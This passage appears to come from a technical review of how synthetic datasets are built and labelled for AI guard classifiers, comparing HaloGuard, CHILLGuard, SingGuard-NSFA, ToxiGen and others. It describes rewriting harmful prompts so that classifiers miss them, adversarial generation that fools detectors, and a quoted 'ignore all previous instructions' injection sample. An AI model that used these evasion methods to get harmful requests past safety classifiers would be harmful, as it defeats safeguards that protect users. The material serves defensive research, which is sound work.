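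Paired counterfactuals can themselves teach the classifier misleading cues. Each of HaloGuard's harmless twins takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or the detection of crime. Under the legal angle, the landlord prompt's twin might be "Which law applies when a landlord turns down a tenant because she comes from that province?" If harmless prompts mention the law much more often than harmful ones, the classifier can learn to treat legal language as a sign of safety, but a landlord looking for a loophole can use the same language. HaloGuard partly guards against this by including harmful prompts with educational or research pretexts and by instructing the generator to reject harmful requests that merely pose as history or fiction.

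### How HaloGuard turns policies into records

Of the 46 policies, 29 describe harms and 17 describe ordinary subjects such as programming or daily life. The builders divided them into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and generated examples for each subcategory. They needed subcategories this narrow because a broad harm such as "violence" has no obvious harmless counterpart, while a specific one such as arson does. The arson entry lists words that an arsonist and a legitimate user might both use, such as "accelerant", and the legitimate activities that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as fire investigation.

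Each subcategory also has settings for how the user asks (directly, in a role-play or hypothetically), how much detail the user wants, and what format the answer should take. Each setting has three values, which gives 27 combinations. The builders use all 27 for the most dangerous subjects and fewer for some sensitive subjects.

Models tend to write neater prompts than people do, so the pipeline gives the generator an existing prompt from a stored collection and has it copy the length and tone. The generator then writes the harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in a single call, so that both have the same style. Model output also tends to run longer than requested, so the builders adjust the requested lengths to compensate. They apply disguises such as role-play frames, unusual spacing and text encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise is not itself a sign of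 harm.

The finished dataset contains three types of record:

| Type | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, close to a particular harm | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless, everyday subjects | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The everyday records address a different kind of false alarm. A classifier trained mostly on dangerous subjects can start to flag ordinary requests unrelated to any forbidden topic because they are long, oddly formatted or unfamiliar.

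*HaloGuard 1.0* describes its pairing as exhaustive and one to one. This is true of the policies, because the build fails if any harmful subcategory lacks a harmless mirror, but it can't be true of the individual records. The builders drew the dataset from a pool containing 155,769 harmless twins. If each twin had its own harmful partner, there would be 311,538 paired records, but only 231,231 records carry a pair number. Some twins must therefore share a harmful partner or have no recorded partner.

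An early version of the dataset included translations of only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. In the current version, both the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair are translated into 46 languages.

That fix only partly worked. In the builders' multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in the Indian-language group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. The builders blame a shortage of harmful training examples in those groups, where harmful records make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the total. Their figures don't support this, because the share is even lower for European languages (26.7%), yet the model flags only 16.2% of harmless prompts in that group. Language can't be the whole explanation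 either, because the model flags 22.1% of the harmless English prompts in this test, compared with an average of 4.3% on seven English benchmarks.

On those seven benchmarks, the same model has an average F1 of 90.9, and the best rival in the comparison has 87.0. The lead over Qwen3Guard is smaller than it appears, because the comparison includes Qwen3Guard only in its strict mode, in which the largest version averages 86.2. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for that version when it picks the better mode for each benchmark, though this favours Qwen3Guard, since a user would need to know in advance which mode to pick. HaloGuard's style examples also include prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks, which gave it some advance exposure. Its scores are good for such a small model, but they don't show how much the pairs contributed.

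### Generators that don't refuse

A model with safety training often refuses to write harmful text or writes a weakened version, which both shrinks and distorts the dataset. HaloGuard used models to translate harmful prompts and typically lost 5% to 20% of them per language to refusals. The models presumably refused the worst prompts most often, so the remaining harmful examples would be milder than the policy intends.

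Refusals can also end up in the data as if they were examples. One model refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English phrases let the refusal through under a harmless label. The builders now embed each translation and compare it with 16 standard refusal phrases, some in languages other than English. They discard the translation if its cosine similarity to any phrase exceeds 0.72.

Many builders avoid the problem by choosing a generator with little or no refusal training, as CHILLGuard's builders did. The Qwen Team used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an early version of Mistral 7B to generate responses to harmful questions about finance, medicine and law, because older models comply more readily.

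The choice of models can create another shortcut, because a classifier could learn to recognise which model wrote a response. Choi and colleagues used Mistral for responses that comply and a newer, larger Google model, Gemma 3, for refusals. Given a harmful prompt, a response in Mistral's style is usually harmful and one in Gemma's style is harmless. Having several models write both kinds of response would reduce the risk, though the builder would still need enough models that comply with harmful prompts.

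### Widening the variety

A model given the same instruction a thousand times tends to repeat itself. Retrieved documents reduce this repetition, as the experiments on product reviews showed, and several dataset builders have tried other remedies.

The Qwen Team wrote a list of keywords for each category and had a model write prompts around one keyword at a time, so that the dataset covers many kinds of explosive, for example, instead of repeating the most familiar one. This method also associates those words with harm unless harmless prompts contain them too, and the bomb and cake pairs don't include such prompts.

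Choi and colleagues applied a similar idea to professional vocabulary. They collected terms from Wikipedia, used GPT-4o to discard those with no likely connection to harm, and had three people vote on the rest, which left 2,646 terms. One is "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts is a request for help misleading investors, but a classifier trained only on the everyday meaning would label it harmless. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts for each term, using the Wikipedia summary as background. The harmless prompts came from a separate process that turned Wikipedia articles into questions, so the harmful and harmless prompts may differ in style as well as intent.

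*SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses the largest group of generators, with 74 open models. Its classifier detects attacks on AI agents, such as attempts to steal passwords or override instructions, and does not cover violence or sexual content. The team divided these attacks into 185 variants, 160 in what users type and 25 in what agents reply, and gave the definition of every variant to all 74 models. For user prompts alone, that makes 11,840 combinations of model and variant (74 × 160).

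Each model wrote risky examples, each paired with a similar harmless one. In one published pair, the risky prompt is a command to ignore all previous instructions, and the harmless one is a request to ignore the user's previous question and start a new topic. In a second round, the models wrote variations on the risky examples from the first. The team then kept about 1,000 examples per variant, balanced across the 74 models so that those that wrote the most would not dominate.

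The team also deleted near-duplicates, comparing risky examples only with other risky ones and harmless examples only with other harmless ones. A risky example and its closely matched harmless counterpart may have almost identical embeddings. A filter that compares all examples and deletes any text with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another could therefore remove the hard negatives that the builder most wants to keep.

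Varied examples are of little use if none resembles what users type. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tries to make generated text more realistic for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. One model, the generator, writes prompts that break a rule. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real prompt and one generated prompt, tries to identify which is which, and gives its reasons. A third model uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's instructions. The cycle repeats until it brings little improvement or reaches a set limit.

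This design is flawed because every real prompt in the training data is safe and every generated one is unsafe, so the discriminator can succeed by detecting harm instead of artificial style. When Lakara and colleagues let the discriminator's instructions evolve too, the instructions drifted towards detecting harm, so the researchers froze them. The discriminator also never checks whether a generated prompt still breaks the rule. The easiest way for a generated prompt to pass as real is to be safe, and it would still enter the training set with the label "unsafe".

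### Keeping the label true

Builders label collected text after it has been written, but they often choose the label for a generated text first and then generate the text to fit. The result may not match the label. A prompt meant to be harmful may be too vague to help anyone do harm, or its harmless counterpart may include the dangerous detail it was supposed to leave out.

The usual safeguard is to have another model label the text, then discard the text if the two labels disagree. The SingGuard Team does this after each stage of generation and again, with a stronger model, at the end. Choi and colleagues had three models assign a category to each example and dropped the 4.8% of specialised examples on which no two agreed. They also removed examples whose final label contradicted the original intention.

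A model used as a checker can also be wrong. HaloGuard's builders used one to confirm that translated prompts were still harmful, but in a trial on 30 Amharic translations, it rejected 29 that a manual review found accurate. The builders switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, where they now rely on filters that catch refusals and garbled text.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) replaces the single check with a debate. Its pipeline first lists the ways cases under a rule can differ, then picks one of these and a label at random. GPT-5-mini writes a borderline case to match, with a reason for the label. One copy of the model, the advocate, always defends the label. Two other copies act as judges and can change their verdicts after hearing the arguments. The pipeline accepts the case if both judges agree with the label within two rounds. Otherwise, the generator revises the case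 using their objections and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

One example concerns a customer-service rule about users who send the same message three times. The generator had to write a conversation that does not count as repetition. In its first version, the user asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing them lowers it. One judge objected that these were versions of a single question. In the revised version, the user asked two of these questions and then asked whether they could cash out early.

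The revision made the label more reliable, but it also made the case easier, because reasonable readers could disagree about the first version. A process that keeps revising until everyone agrees may remove many of the borderline cases that the generator was meant to produce. In one task, the judges disagreed with each other or with the intended label in more than 30% of 1,350 debates.

### What the comparisons isolate

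The direct way to test a design choice is an ablation, in which the builder removes one component, retrains the classifier and compares the scores. The six papers report the following:

| Component | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard's paired counterfactuals | None | |
| Qwen3Guard's keywords and pairs | None | |
| SingGuard-NSFA's 74 generators | None that varies their number | |
| ExpGuard's specialised examples | With and without them | F1 on its own test prompts: 93.3 and 85.3 |
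| Fence's discriminator loop | Full loop and a single pass | F1 averaged over both classes: 0.92 and 0.86 for prompt injection, 0.66 and 0.45 for off-topic questions |
| BARRED's range of cases | More or fewer kinds of case | Accuracy rises, by less each time |
| BARRED's debate | Debate, no check, and one model correcting itself | Accuracy on human-written or human-labelled cases: 0.85, 0.58 and 0.53 |

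No paper in this group has shown that the pairs work, although three of the six datasets contain them. The reasoning behind them is good, and the earlier findings on revised documents support it. HaloGuard has a low rate of false alarms on English benchmarks, but it combines pairs with everyday harmless prompts, style examples, disguises and translation, and any of these could account for the low rate.

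The effect of the number of generators is also untested. The SingGuard Team compared its first round of generation, its second and the two combined, but all 74 models took part in each round. The largest classifier's F1 on the team's own test prompts stayed between 96.6 and 97.0. Ten models might have done as well as 74, or the last few dozen might have supplied important unusual examples.

BARRED offers the best evidence that checking labels is worthwhile. A model trained on unchecked labels did little better than guessing. But this doesn't show that the debate itself caused the improvement, because removing it also removed the filtering and revisions. Mazza and Levi also didn't compare debate with a vote between two judges who never see an argument, which would take less computation and might provide most of the benefit. Their rules, which cover topics such as repeated messages and health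 advice, are also narrower than most content policies.

The evidence for Fence is weaker. Its test sets contain only real prompts, which is a strength, but the one for off-topic questions has just 154 safe prompts and 46 unsafe ones. A classifier that never flags anything would be right 77% of the time, slightly more often than Fence's classifier at 76%. Fence's classifier still has the higher averaged F1, because it catches some of the off-topic questions. The six-point gain on prompt injection was measured on a larger test set of 581 prompts.

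ExpGuard's eight-point gain is large, but the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. On other teams' prompt benchmarks, the specialised examples added only 0.6 points. This could mean that the classifier learned professional vocabulary that those benchmarks seldom use, or that it learned the style of a particular generator.

SingGuard-NSFA gives some idea of the size of that second effect, because the team also tested its classifiers on material from five public datasets. The largest classifier's F1 fell from 97.0 on the team's own prompts to 91.3 on the outside material. This understates the change, because two-thirds of the outside items are risky, and a high share of risky items raises F1. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier flagged about 4% of harmless prompts in the team's own test and 33% in the outside test. The harmless items in the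 outside test came from collections of attacks, so they may be unusually difficult or even mislabelled. Still, the increase is large for a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of harmless prompts, many of them written as twins. Those twins may cover the kinds of harmless but risky-looking prompts that 74 models produce, and miss many that occur elsewhere.

Astroware could test the effect of the pairs by replacing the harmless twins with the same number of everyday prompts, retraining the smaller HaloGuard, and comparing false alarms on sensitive but harmless questions written by people. This would take little compute, since one training run of that model takes eight hours on two Nvidia H100 processors.

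## How is explicit harmful text rewritten into implicit form, and does its label survive?

Most of the harmful text that builders collect is explicit. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) measured the share of hateful posts in earlier datasets that contain swear words or slurs. It was 70% and 74% in two Twitter datasets whose builders had searched for offensive terms. Generated text can also be explicit, since a model asked for a harmful prompt about landlords will often name the harm. Such examples give a classifier little training on implicit texts like the remark about the new colleague and the drawer lock.

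Dataset builders can produce implicit examples by having a model rewrite a labelled explicit text so that the harm is less obvious, then keeping the original label. But the rewrite can remove the harm itself along with the signs of it. The text is then harmless but still labelled harmful, which is a case of label drift.

### Implicit hate that people wrote

Before language models could write convincingly, dataset builders had to find implicit text. ElSherief and colleagues looked for it among organised hate groups, which often use coded language to avoid moderation. They collected 4.7 million tweets that 24 accounts had posted or shared between 2015 and 2017, and kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed as explicit any tweet that an existing classifier flagged as offensive or that contained a word from either of two lists of swear words and slurs.

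Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet, and all three agreed on 45.6% of them. A majority labelled 4,909 tweets implicitly hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted these into kinds, such as irony, stereotypes and "white grievance" (the claim that the majority is the real victim). They rejected 756 (about 15%) as not hateful, even though the tweets came from hate groups and nobody had rewritten them.

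Irony, threats and claims of inferiority were rare, so the researchers trained a classifier on the first labels, used it to find more tweets of these kinds, and added others from two existing datasets. The finished Implicit Hate Corpus has 22,584 tweets, 6,346 of them implicitly hateful.

The paper's best classifier had an F1 of 70.4 on this corpus, compared with 55.2 for Perspective API. The best classifier missed 36% of incitement, 30% of grievance and 23% of stereotypes, but only 12% of inferiority claims, 9% of irony and 6% of threats. The last three are the only kinds for which the researchers had used a classifier to find extra tweets. They had warned that tweets found this way may be easier to classify, and these figures suggest they were right.

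### ToxiGen and the first measurement of drift

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write implicit hate instead. For each of 13 minority groups, the researchers prepared a set of toxic example sentences and a set of harmless ones. They gave GPT-3 several examples from one set to generate a similar sentence, which received the same label. This produced 274,186 statements, about half of them labelled toxic.

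The researchers count 98.2% of the statements as implicit, but they only check for words on a profanity list. An openly hostile statement such as "People from that town are thieves, so don't hire them" would count as implicit.

About 5% of the statements came from a method called ALICE, which sets the language model against a hate-speech classifier. A language model writes a sentence piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations. ALICE scores each continuation by adding, with equal weight, the logarithm of the language model's probability for it and the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the sentence so far has the opposite label to the one intended. Suppose GPT-3 has seen toxic examples and gives two continuations probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, while the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60 of being harmless. The products are 0.02 and 0.06, so ALICE prefers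 the second, which the classifier is more likely to miss.

To compare ALICE with ordinary generation, the researchers used each method to generate one statement from each of 62 toxic and 63 harmless prompts, then asked annotators to judge the statements.

| | Ordinary generation | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic label confirmed | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Harmless label confirmed | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Statements that fooled the classifier | 16.8% | 26.4% |

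ALICE fooled the classifier more often, but most of its toxic labels no longer held. Some of the unconfirmed statements were ambiguous rather than harmless, and 62 toxic prompts is a small sample. Still, the difference is 17 statements, and it arises because ALICE favours wording that looks harmless to a classifier, which includes most wording that really is harmless.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also report that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. This is consistent with the table, because "toxic" here appears to mean statements the annotators had already judged toxic, not all statements with a toxic label.

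ToxiGen was useful despite its wrong labels. Fine-tuning on it raised the AUC of two existing classifiers on the Implicit Hate Corpus from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.57 to 0.66. Their AUC rose much more on ToxiGen's own human-checked test set, from 0.57 to 0.96 and from 0.57 to 0.93, so much of what they learned was specific to GPT-3's statements. ALICE's harder statements didn't help much more than the ordinary ones. With equal amounts of training data, they gave a higher AUC in four of six comparisons on human-written datasets, by at most 0.03, and a lower AUC in the other two, by up to 0.05.

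### What CHILLGuard's rewriting changes

Yu and colleagues started from 46,742 prompts that people had typed into live services. They kept 3,697 of them unchanged and used the rest only as material for rewriting. This produced 109,312 prompts, 60,952 labelled safe and 48,360 unsafe. Unsafe rewrites make up about a quarter of the unsafe examples in the training set.

The paper lists 22 methods for unsafe text, divided among the taxonomy's broad categories. Most of them fall into four families.

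| What changes | Effect on the text | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and sound | Similar-sounding or similar-looking characters, or symbols, replace a sensitive word | Small, if readers can still decode the word |
| Allusion | A proverb, historical event or literary figure stands in for the real subject | Readers who don't know the reference see nothing harmful |
| Tone | Irony, excessive praise or joking replaces open hostility | Readers may take the words at face value |
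| Framing | The request becomes a hypothetical case, a report of what others say, or a question about rules | The new question may be a legitimate one |

Reframing a request can change what the user is asking for, unlike respelling, which only hides a word. Framing methods are especially common for commercial violations and infringements of personal rights.

For the category of wrong and useless answers, the rewrite creates the fault instead of concealing it. The methods insert errors into correct material or replace specific advice with empty phrases.

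Yu and colleagues rewrote safe prompts with nine other methods, such as changing the tense, adding details or turning a question into a statement, none of which uses puns, allusions or irony. A classifier could therefore learn to treat wordplay itself as a sign of harm and flag innocent puns. HaloGuard's builders avoided this problem by applying the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts. CHILLGuard has some protection because a panel of models relabelled all the rewrites and may have moved some disguised but harmless ones to the safe class. Yu and colleagues do not report how many labels the panel changed.

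### The generator-classifier loop

A second round of rewriting happens during training. Yu and colleagues modelled it on DuoGuard, a guard model for English, French, German and Spanish that Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. DuoGuard's builders had few examples in languages other than English, so they used a generator to write new ones based on existing texts. They added the examples the classifier got wrong to its training data and trained the generator to produce more like them.

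CHILLGuard's version works as follows:

1. The builders train a first classifier on the 405,007 training examples, which serve as seeds.
2. An uncensored model with 8 billion parameters, the generator, writes four rewrites of every seed. A second classifier trains on the seeds and rewrites together.
3. The second classifier labels each rewrite safe or unsafe, and the generator gives each one a quality score from 1 to 5.
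4. The builders sort the rewrites into four levels, form pairs from them, and train the generator to prefer one member of each pair.
5. The trained generator writes a new set of rewrites. The final classifier trains on these and the original seeds.

The levels depend on whether the classifier's answer matches the label and on the quality score.

| | Quality 3 or higher | Quality below 3 |
|---|---|---|
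| Classifier disagrees with the label | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Classifier agrees with the label | Level 4 | Level 3 |

Each pair has a rewrite to prefer and a rewrite to avoid. The builders first try to pair a preferred level 1 rewrite with a level 4 rewrite. If they can't, they try level 1 with level 3, then level 2 with level 4. In every case, the classifier gets the preferred rewrite "wrong".

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each rewrite, DPO computes *r*, the logarithm of its probability under the generator being trained divided by its probability under the original generator. It then minimises

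loss = −log σ(β × (*r* of the preferred rewrite − *r* of the rejected one)),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) and β controls how strongly the method holds the generator to its original behaviour. At the start both values of *r* are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred rewrite and halves that of the other, the values become 0.693 and −0.693. With β at 0.1, CHILLGuard's starting value, the loss falls to 0.626.

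The variant, model-aware DPO, adjusts β for each batch of 16 pairs. It raises β when the generator already separates the preferred rewrites from the rejected ones by more than its running average, and lowers β when it separates them by less. This is meant to change the generator more on batches where it still has something to learn.

### How the loop can reward a wrong label

Suppose the seed is the earlier prompt "Write a letter turning down a tenant because she comes from that province", labelled "unsafe". It could be rewritten as a request for a letter telling her that the building suits people who grew up nearby, or for a letter explaining how landlords choose between applicants. The first request is still discriminatory, while the second is an ordinary request. A good classifier might give the first a 0.60 probability of being unsafe and the second 0.05.

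In the theory behind DuoGuard, the generator's reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the seed's label. The reward is 0.51 for the discriminatory rewrite and 3.00 for the ordinary one. The generator gets nearly six times the reward for a text that is no longer harmful, because the classifier's correct answer is scored against the seed's label and counts as a mistake.

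This gets worse as the classifier improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites of unsafe seeds have become harmless, and the classifier correctly labels 95 of them as harmless.

| Harmful rewrites caught | Real misses | Harmless rewrites counted as misses | Share of "misses" with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 95 | 35% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

Only 10% of all the rewrites have a wrong label in this example, but selecting for the classifier's errors concentrates them.

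Deng and colleagues prove that their game converges to an equilibrium, at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because it takes for granted that each rewrite keeps its seed's label. The best possible classifier in this game estimates the probability that a rewrite came from a harmful seed. That equals the probability that the rewrite is harmful only if no labels drift. (The proof also requires a large β, and the 0.01 used in the experiments is too small to meet its condition.)

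The practical version of DuoGuard checks whether each rewrite still roughly fits its seed's label. The original generator rates the rewrite's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and DuoGuard keeps it only if the rating is 2 or less for a harmless seed, or 3 or more for a harmful one. During generator training, a rewrite that the classifier gets wrong can never be the preferred one if its rating doesn't fit the label. This check addresses the right problem, but it is fairly weak because the rater is the same model that wrote the first rewrites.

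CHILLGuard keeps the five-point scale but uses it for the generator's rating of the rewrite's quality, and Yu and colleagues do not give the criteria. If quality includes keeping the original intent, the score offers some protection against rewrites that lose it, but if quality mostly means fluent Chinese, a well-written harmless question would score high and be placed in level 1. Even a low score doesn't exclude a rewrite, because level 2 can be preferred to level 4.

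The rewrites appear to inherit their seeds' labels, which Yu and colleagues call the ground truth. The panel of models relabelled the 405,007 examples before the loop began, but the paper doesn't describe any labelling of the rewrites themselves. Yu and colleagues don't give the final number of training texts. If they kept all four rewrites of every seed, about 1.6 million of 2 million texts, or 80%, had inherited labels.

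The order of the steps adds to the risk. CHILLGuard's second classifier has already been trained on the rewrites and their inherited labels when it classifies them, whereas DuoGuard's classifier has not yet been trained on the rewrites it classifies. If CHILLGuard's classifier still predicts a different label after that training, the inherited label is more likely than most to be wrong, yet the loop prefers rewrites for which this happens.

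### The published rewrites

Yu and colleagues print three unsafe seeds with the rewrites from their trained generator, as evidence that it hides harmful intent well. One seed is a request for a passage that stereotypes a religious group. Its rewrite is a request for an analysis of how the media stereotype such a group and so feed prejudice, which a journalism student might make. Another seed concerns selling drugs at work. Its rewrite doesn't mention drugs and reads as a remark about attending discreetly to private matters on a busy day. The third rewrite, about collecting users' details through an app promotion, is less clearly harmless, since it mentions enticing people to give up personal information.

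The first two rewrites look like label drift. A reader who knows the seeds can see a connection, but a classifier receives only the rewrite, and someone with no bad intentions could have written the same words. A classifier trained to label them "unsafe" will learn to block media criticism and office small talk.

The rewrites produced with standard DPO stay closer to the seeds and keep more of the words that reveal the harm. Yu and colleagues count this as a weakness because it makes the rewrites easier to classify, but it also makes their labels more reliable. Three examples can't show how common drift is, although the researchers chose them as representative and don't seem to have thought any were mislabelled.

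### Does the loop help anyway?

The scores on CHILLGuard's test set are evidence against the worst case. The table gives the F1 for classifiers of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| Seeds and rewrites by the untrained generator | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| Seeds and rewrites after standard DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
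| Seeds and rewrites after model-aware DPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

Adding the rewrites raised the 8B model's F1 by 11 points, which would be unlikely if most of the inherited labels were wrong. About half of that gain came from the untrained generator, before it was rewarded for fooling the classifier. Some of the 11-point gain may be due simply to more training, since four rewrites per seed give the classifier five times as much text. Yu and colleagues did not try training on an equal amount of plain paraphrase or making more passes over the seeds.

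The comparison between the untrained and trained generators is fairer, because both wrote four rewrites per seed. Training the generator with either form of DPO added about 3 to 5 points for the two larger classifiers. For the smallest classifier, standard DPO lowered the score by 5 points, while the model-aware version raised it by 5. Either drift or ordinary instability in training could explain that drop.

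F1 on this test set is also a poor way to detect the errors we would expect from drift, which are false alarms on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. These errors lower F1 only if the test set contains enough such questions. Yu and colleagues do not report false-positive rates.

### Checking whether the harm is still there

A builder can ask a model to judge whether each rewrite keeps its seed's intent. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-30B score prompts for fidelity to the seed's meaning, difficulty of detection and naturalness, but they report only the average of the three scores. For the 8B classifier, that average was 5.53 for the seeds, 6.16 after standard DPO and 6.28 after model-aware DPO.

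The average score doesn't show whether a rewrite has drifted from its seed's meaning. A rewrite with 9 for fidelity, 3 for difficulty and 6 for naturalness averages 6, and so does one with 3, 9 and 6. A seed is perfectly faithful to itself, so the seeds' low average presumably comes from being easy to detect. A rewrite could therefore average higher than its seed by gaining more in difficulty than it loses in fidelity. It would be much more informative to publish the fidelity scores separately and discard rewrites that score below some minimum for fidelity.

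Even a separate fidelity score has a weakness. A judge who has read the seed knows what to look for and, in the media example, might see the old intent in the new question. Blind relabelling avoids this by giving the labeller only the rewrite, which is all the classifier will receive, and asking whether it breaks the policy.

In blind relabelling, a labeller who misses subtle harm will mark some good rewrites as harmless, and the builder will lose the difficult examples that the rewriting was meant to supply. Using a labeller much stronger than the classifier reduces this loss. But if even a strong labeller can't find the harm without seeing the seed, "safe" is the right label, even though the seed was harmful.

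People can check a sample of the labels. ToxiGen's comparison of 250 statements was enough to reveal a large problem. For CHILLGuard's loop, a builder could randomly draw 400 rewrites that inherited the label "unsafe" but that the classifier marked safe. If people found 100 of them harmless, the estimated share of wrong labels in that group would be 25%, give or take about 4 points. Yu and colleagues had people check 1,000 prompts, but drew them from the finished training and test sets, which don't include the loop's rewrites.

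The annotators could also write down whom each text targets and what it implies, as ElSherief and colleagues had two people do for each implicit tweet. An annotator who has to complete the sentence "this prompt is really asking for ..." can't mark a text as harmful merely because it seems suspicious. If two annotators complete the sentence in unrelated ways, the harm probably isn't in the text.

### Training without the rewritten prompts

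Yu and colleagues also trained CHILLGuard without what they call the prompt-engineering rewriting mechanism.

| Size | Without rewriting | Full version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 75.81 | 82.72 | 6.9 |
| 4B | 84.78 | 89.43 | 4.7 |
| 8B | 85.30 | 89.77 | 4.5 |

They don't say exactly what they removed for the version "without rewriting". It could be the 77,351 rewritten prompts in the training set, the loop's rewrites, or both. The 8B classifier scores only 78.87 when it trains on the seeds without the loop. The version "without rewriting" scores more than 6 points higher, so it almost certainly kept the loop and left out the 77,351 prompts. Those prompts were also seeds, so removing them would also remove up to 309,404 of the loop's rewrites.

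The experiment therefore changes both the amount and the kind of training data. It removes 19% of the classifier's seeds, including a quarter of the unsafe ones, without replacing them. The builders could have substituted the 43,045 real prompts that they had used only as source text for the rewrites. Training on those prompts instead would show whether the rewriting itself helped or only the extra examples did.

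As with retrieval, the test set favours the full version, because most of its prompts came from the same rewriting methods.

For the 8B model, the rewritten prompts added 6 points on political content and on wrong or useless answers, but only 1 point on infringements of personal rights. The public datasets in the training set may already cover privacy and personal harm well, so the rewrites would add less there.

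### Rewriting patients' questions to be more severe

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used rewriting for the opposite purpose in a clinical project. They wanted a fast way to spot urgent messages to a cancer hospital's chatbot. They had 79,658 search queries from a Czech cancer centre's website. Two oncologists on the team helped define grades from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, where 2 means an emergency, and for psychological urgency, where 2 means suicidal intent. Only 28 queries had the highest medical grade, and only 2 had the highest psychological grade.

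The researchers saved those 30 for evaluation and had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrite milder queries into severe ones with the same topic and a similar length and tone. A question about a side effect might become a report that the patient can't breathe. These rewrites are meant to change the label, but a rewritten query may not be severe enough for its new one.

GPT-5.4-mini, a model from a different company, then graded every rewrite without being shown the intended grade. The researchers kept only the rewrites whose intended grade it confirmed: 94% for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency. The other 6% to 10% failed even though the rewriting made the danger more obvious. CHILLGuard's loop is designed to make the danger less obvious, so its failure rate is likely to be higher.

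The finished classifier scores a query by how far its embedding points in the average direction from mild to severe. To find that direction, the researchers took each pair of mild and severe queries on the same topic, subtracted the mild query's embedding from the severe one's, and averaged the differences. Pairing by topic helps cancel out the subject matter, much as a paired counterfactual does.

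Řeháček and colleagues based their main results on 90 real queries that two oncologists had graded. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises an error of two grades more than an error of one. The classifier scored 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, while the two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96. The classifier's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose its settings on the same 90 queries.

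They also tested on 110 synthetic queries. The language models they used for comparison mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.89 on the real queries, but between 0.94 and 0.99 on the synthetic ones. Testing only on generated text can therefore overstate how well a model handles real queries.

The new classifier rated none of the 28 real emergencies, as graded by GPT-5.4, as harmless, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy-reading classifier, rated 8 of them as harmless. But the new classifier also flagged 19.5% of harmless queries, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged none. This is reasonable evidence that training on verified rewrites can carry over to real emergencies. There is almost no such evidence for suicidal intent, because the logs contained only two real cases.

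## How does a panel of models assign labels, and what does its agreement prove?

Texts that builders retrieve, generate or rewrite have only provisional labels. These labels are hard to check by hand in a dataset as large as CHILLGuard, which has more than 450,000 prompts. Many builders instead have several models, called a jury, label every text, and then combine the votes.

Yu and colleagues call this step label calibration, although "calibration" more often refers to probabilities. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, among the texts it rates 80% likely to be harmful, about 80% are harmful. Label calibration corrects labels and doesn't produce a probability, although the share of votes for a label can look like one. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had panels of three small models vote on responses from phi-4, a Microsoft model. When at least two of the three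 voted "harmful", the response was harmful about 9% of the time in the typical panel. Only about 1% of phi-4's responses were harmful, so false alarms outnumbered real cases even though the false-alarm rate was low.

### Voting rules

Suppose a panel of four models classifies the remark about the new colleague and the drawer lock. The label depends on both their votes and the rule for combining them.

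| Rule | Vote of 4–0 | Vote of 3–1 | Vote of 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Accept the label | Accept the majority's label | No result |
| Majority with a tie-breaker | Accept the label | Accept the majority's label | Another model decides |
| Unanimity with referral | Accept the label | People decide | People decide |
| Unanimity with discarding | Accept the label | Drop the text | Drop the text |

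A majority rule treats a 3–1 vote the same as a 4–0 vote, so a user of the finished dataset can't tell which labels were disputed unless the builder also publishes the votes. With an odd number of models and only two labels, there is always a majority, so the rule never marks a text as uncertain. Referring disputed texts to human reviewers takes the most effort, but it focuses their time on the texts where the models disagree. Discarding those texts is easy but removes them from the dataset.

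Harm categories require a separate rule, because models that agree a text is unsafe may name different harms. Dataset builders have accepted every category that any model on the panel names, required all models to list the same categories, or let one model choose.

### CHILLGuard's jury

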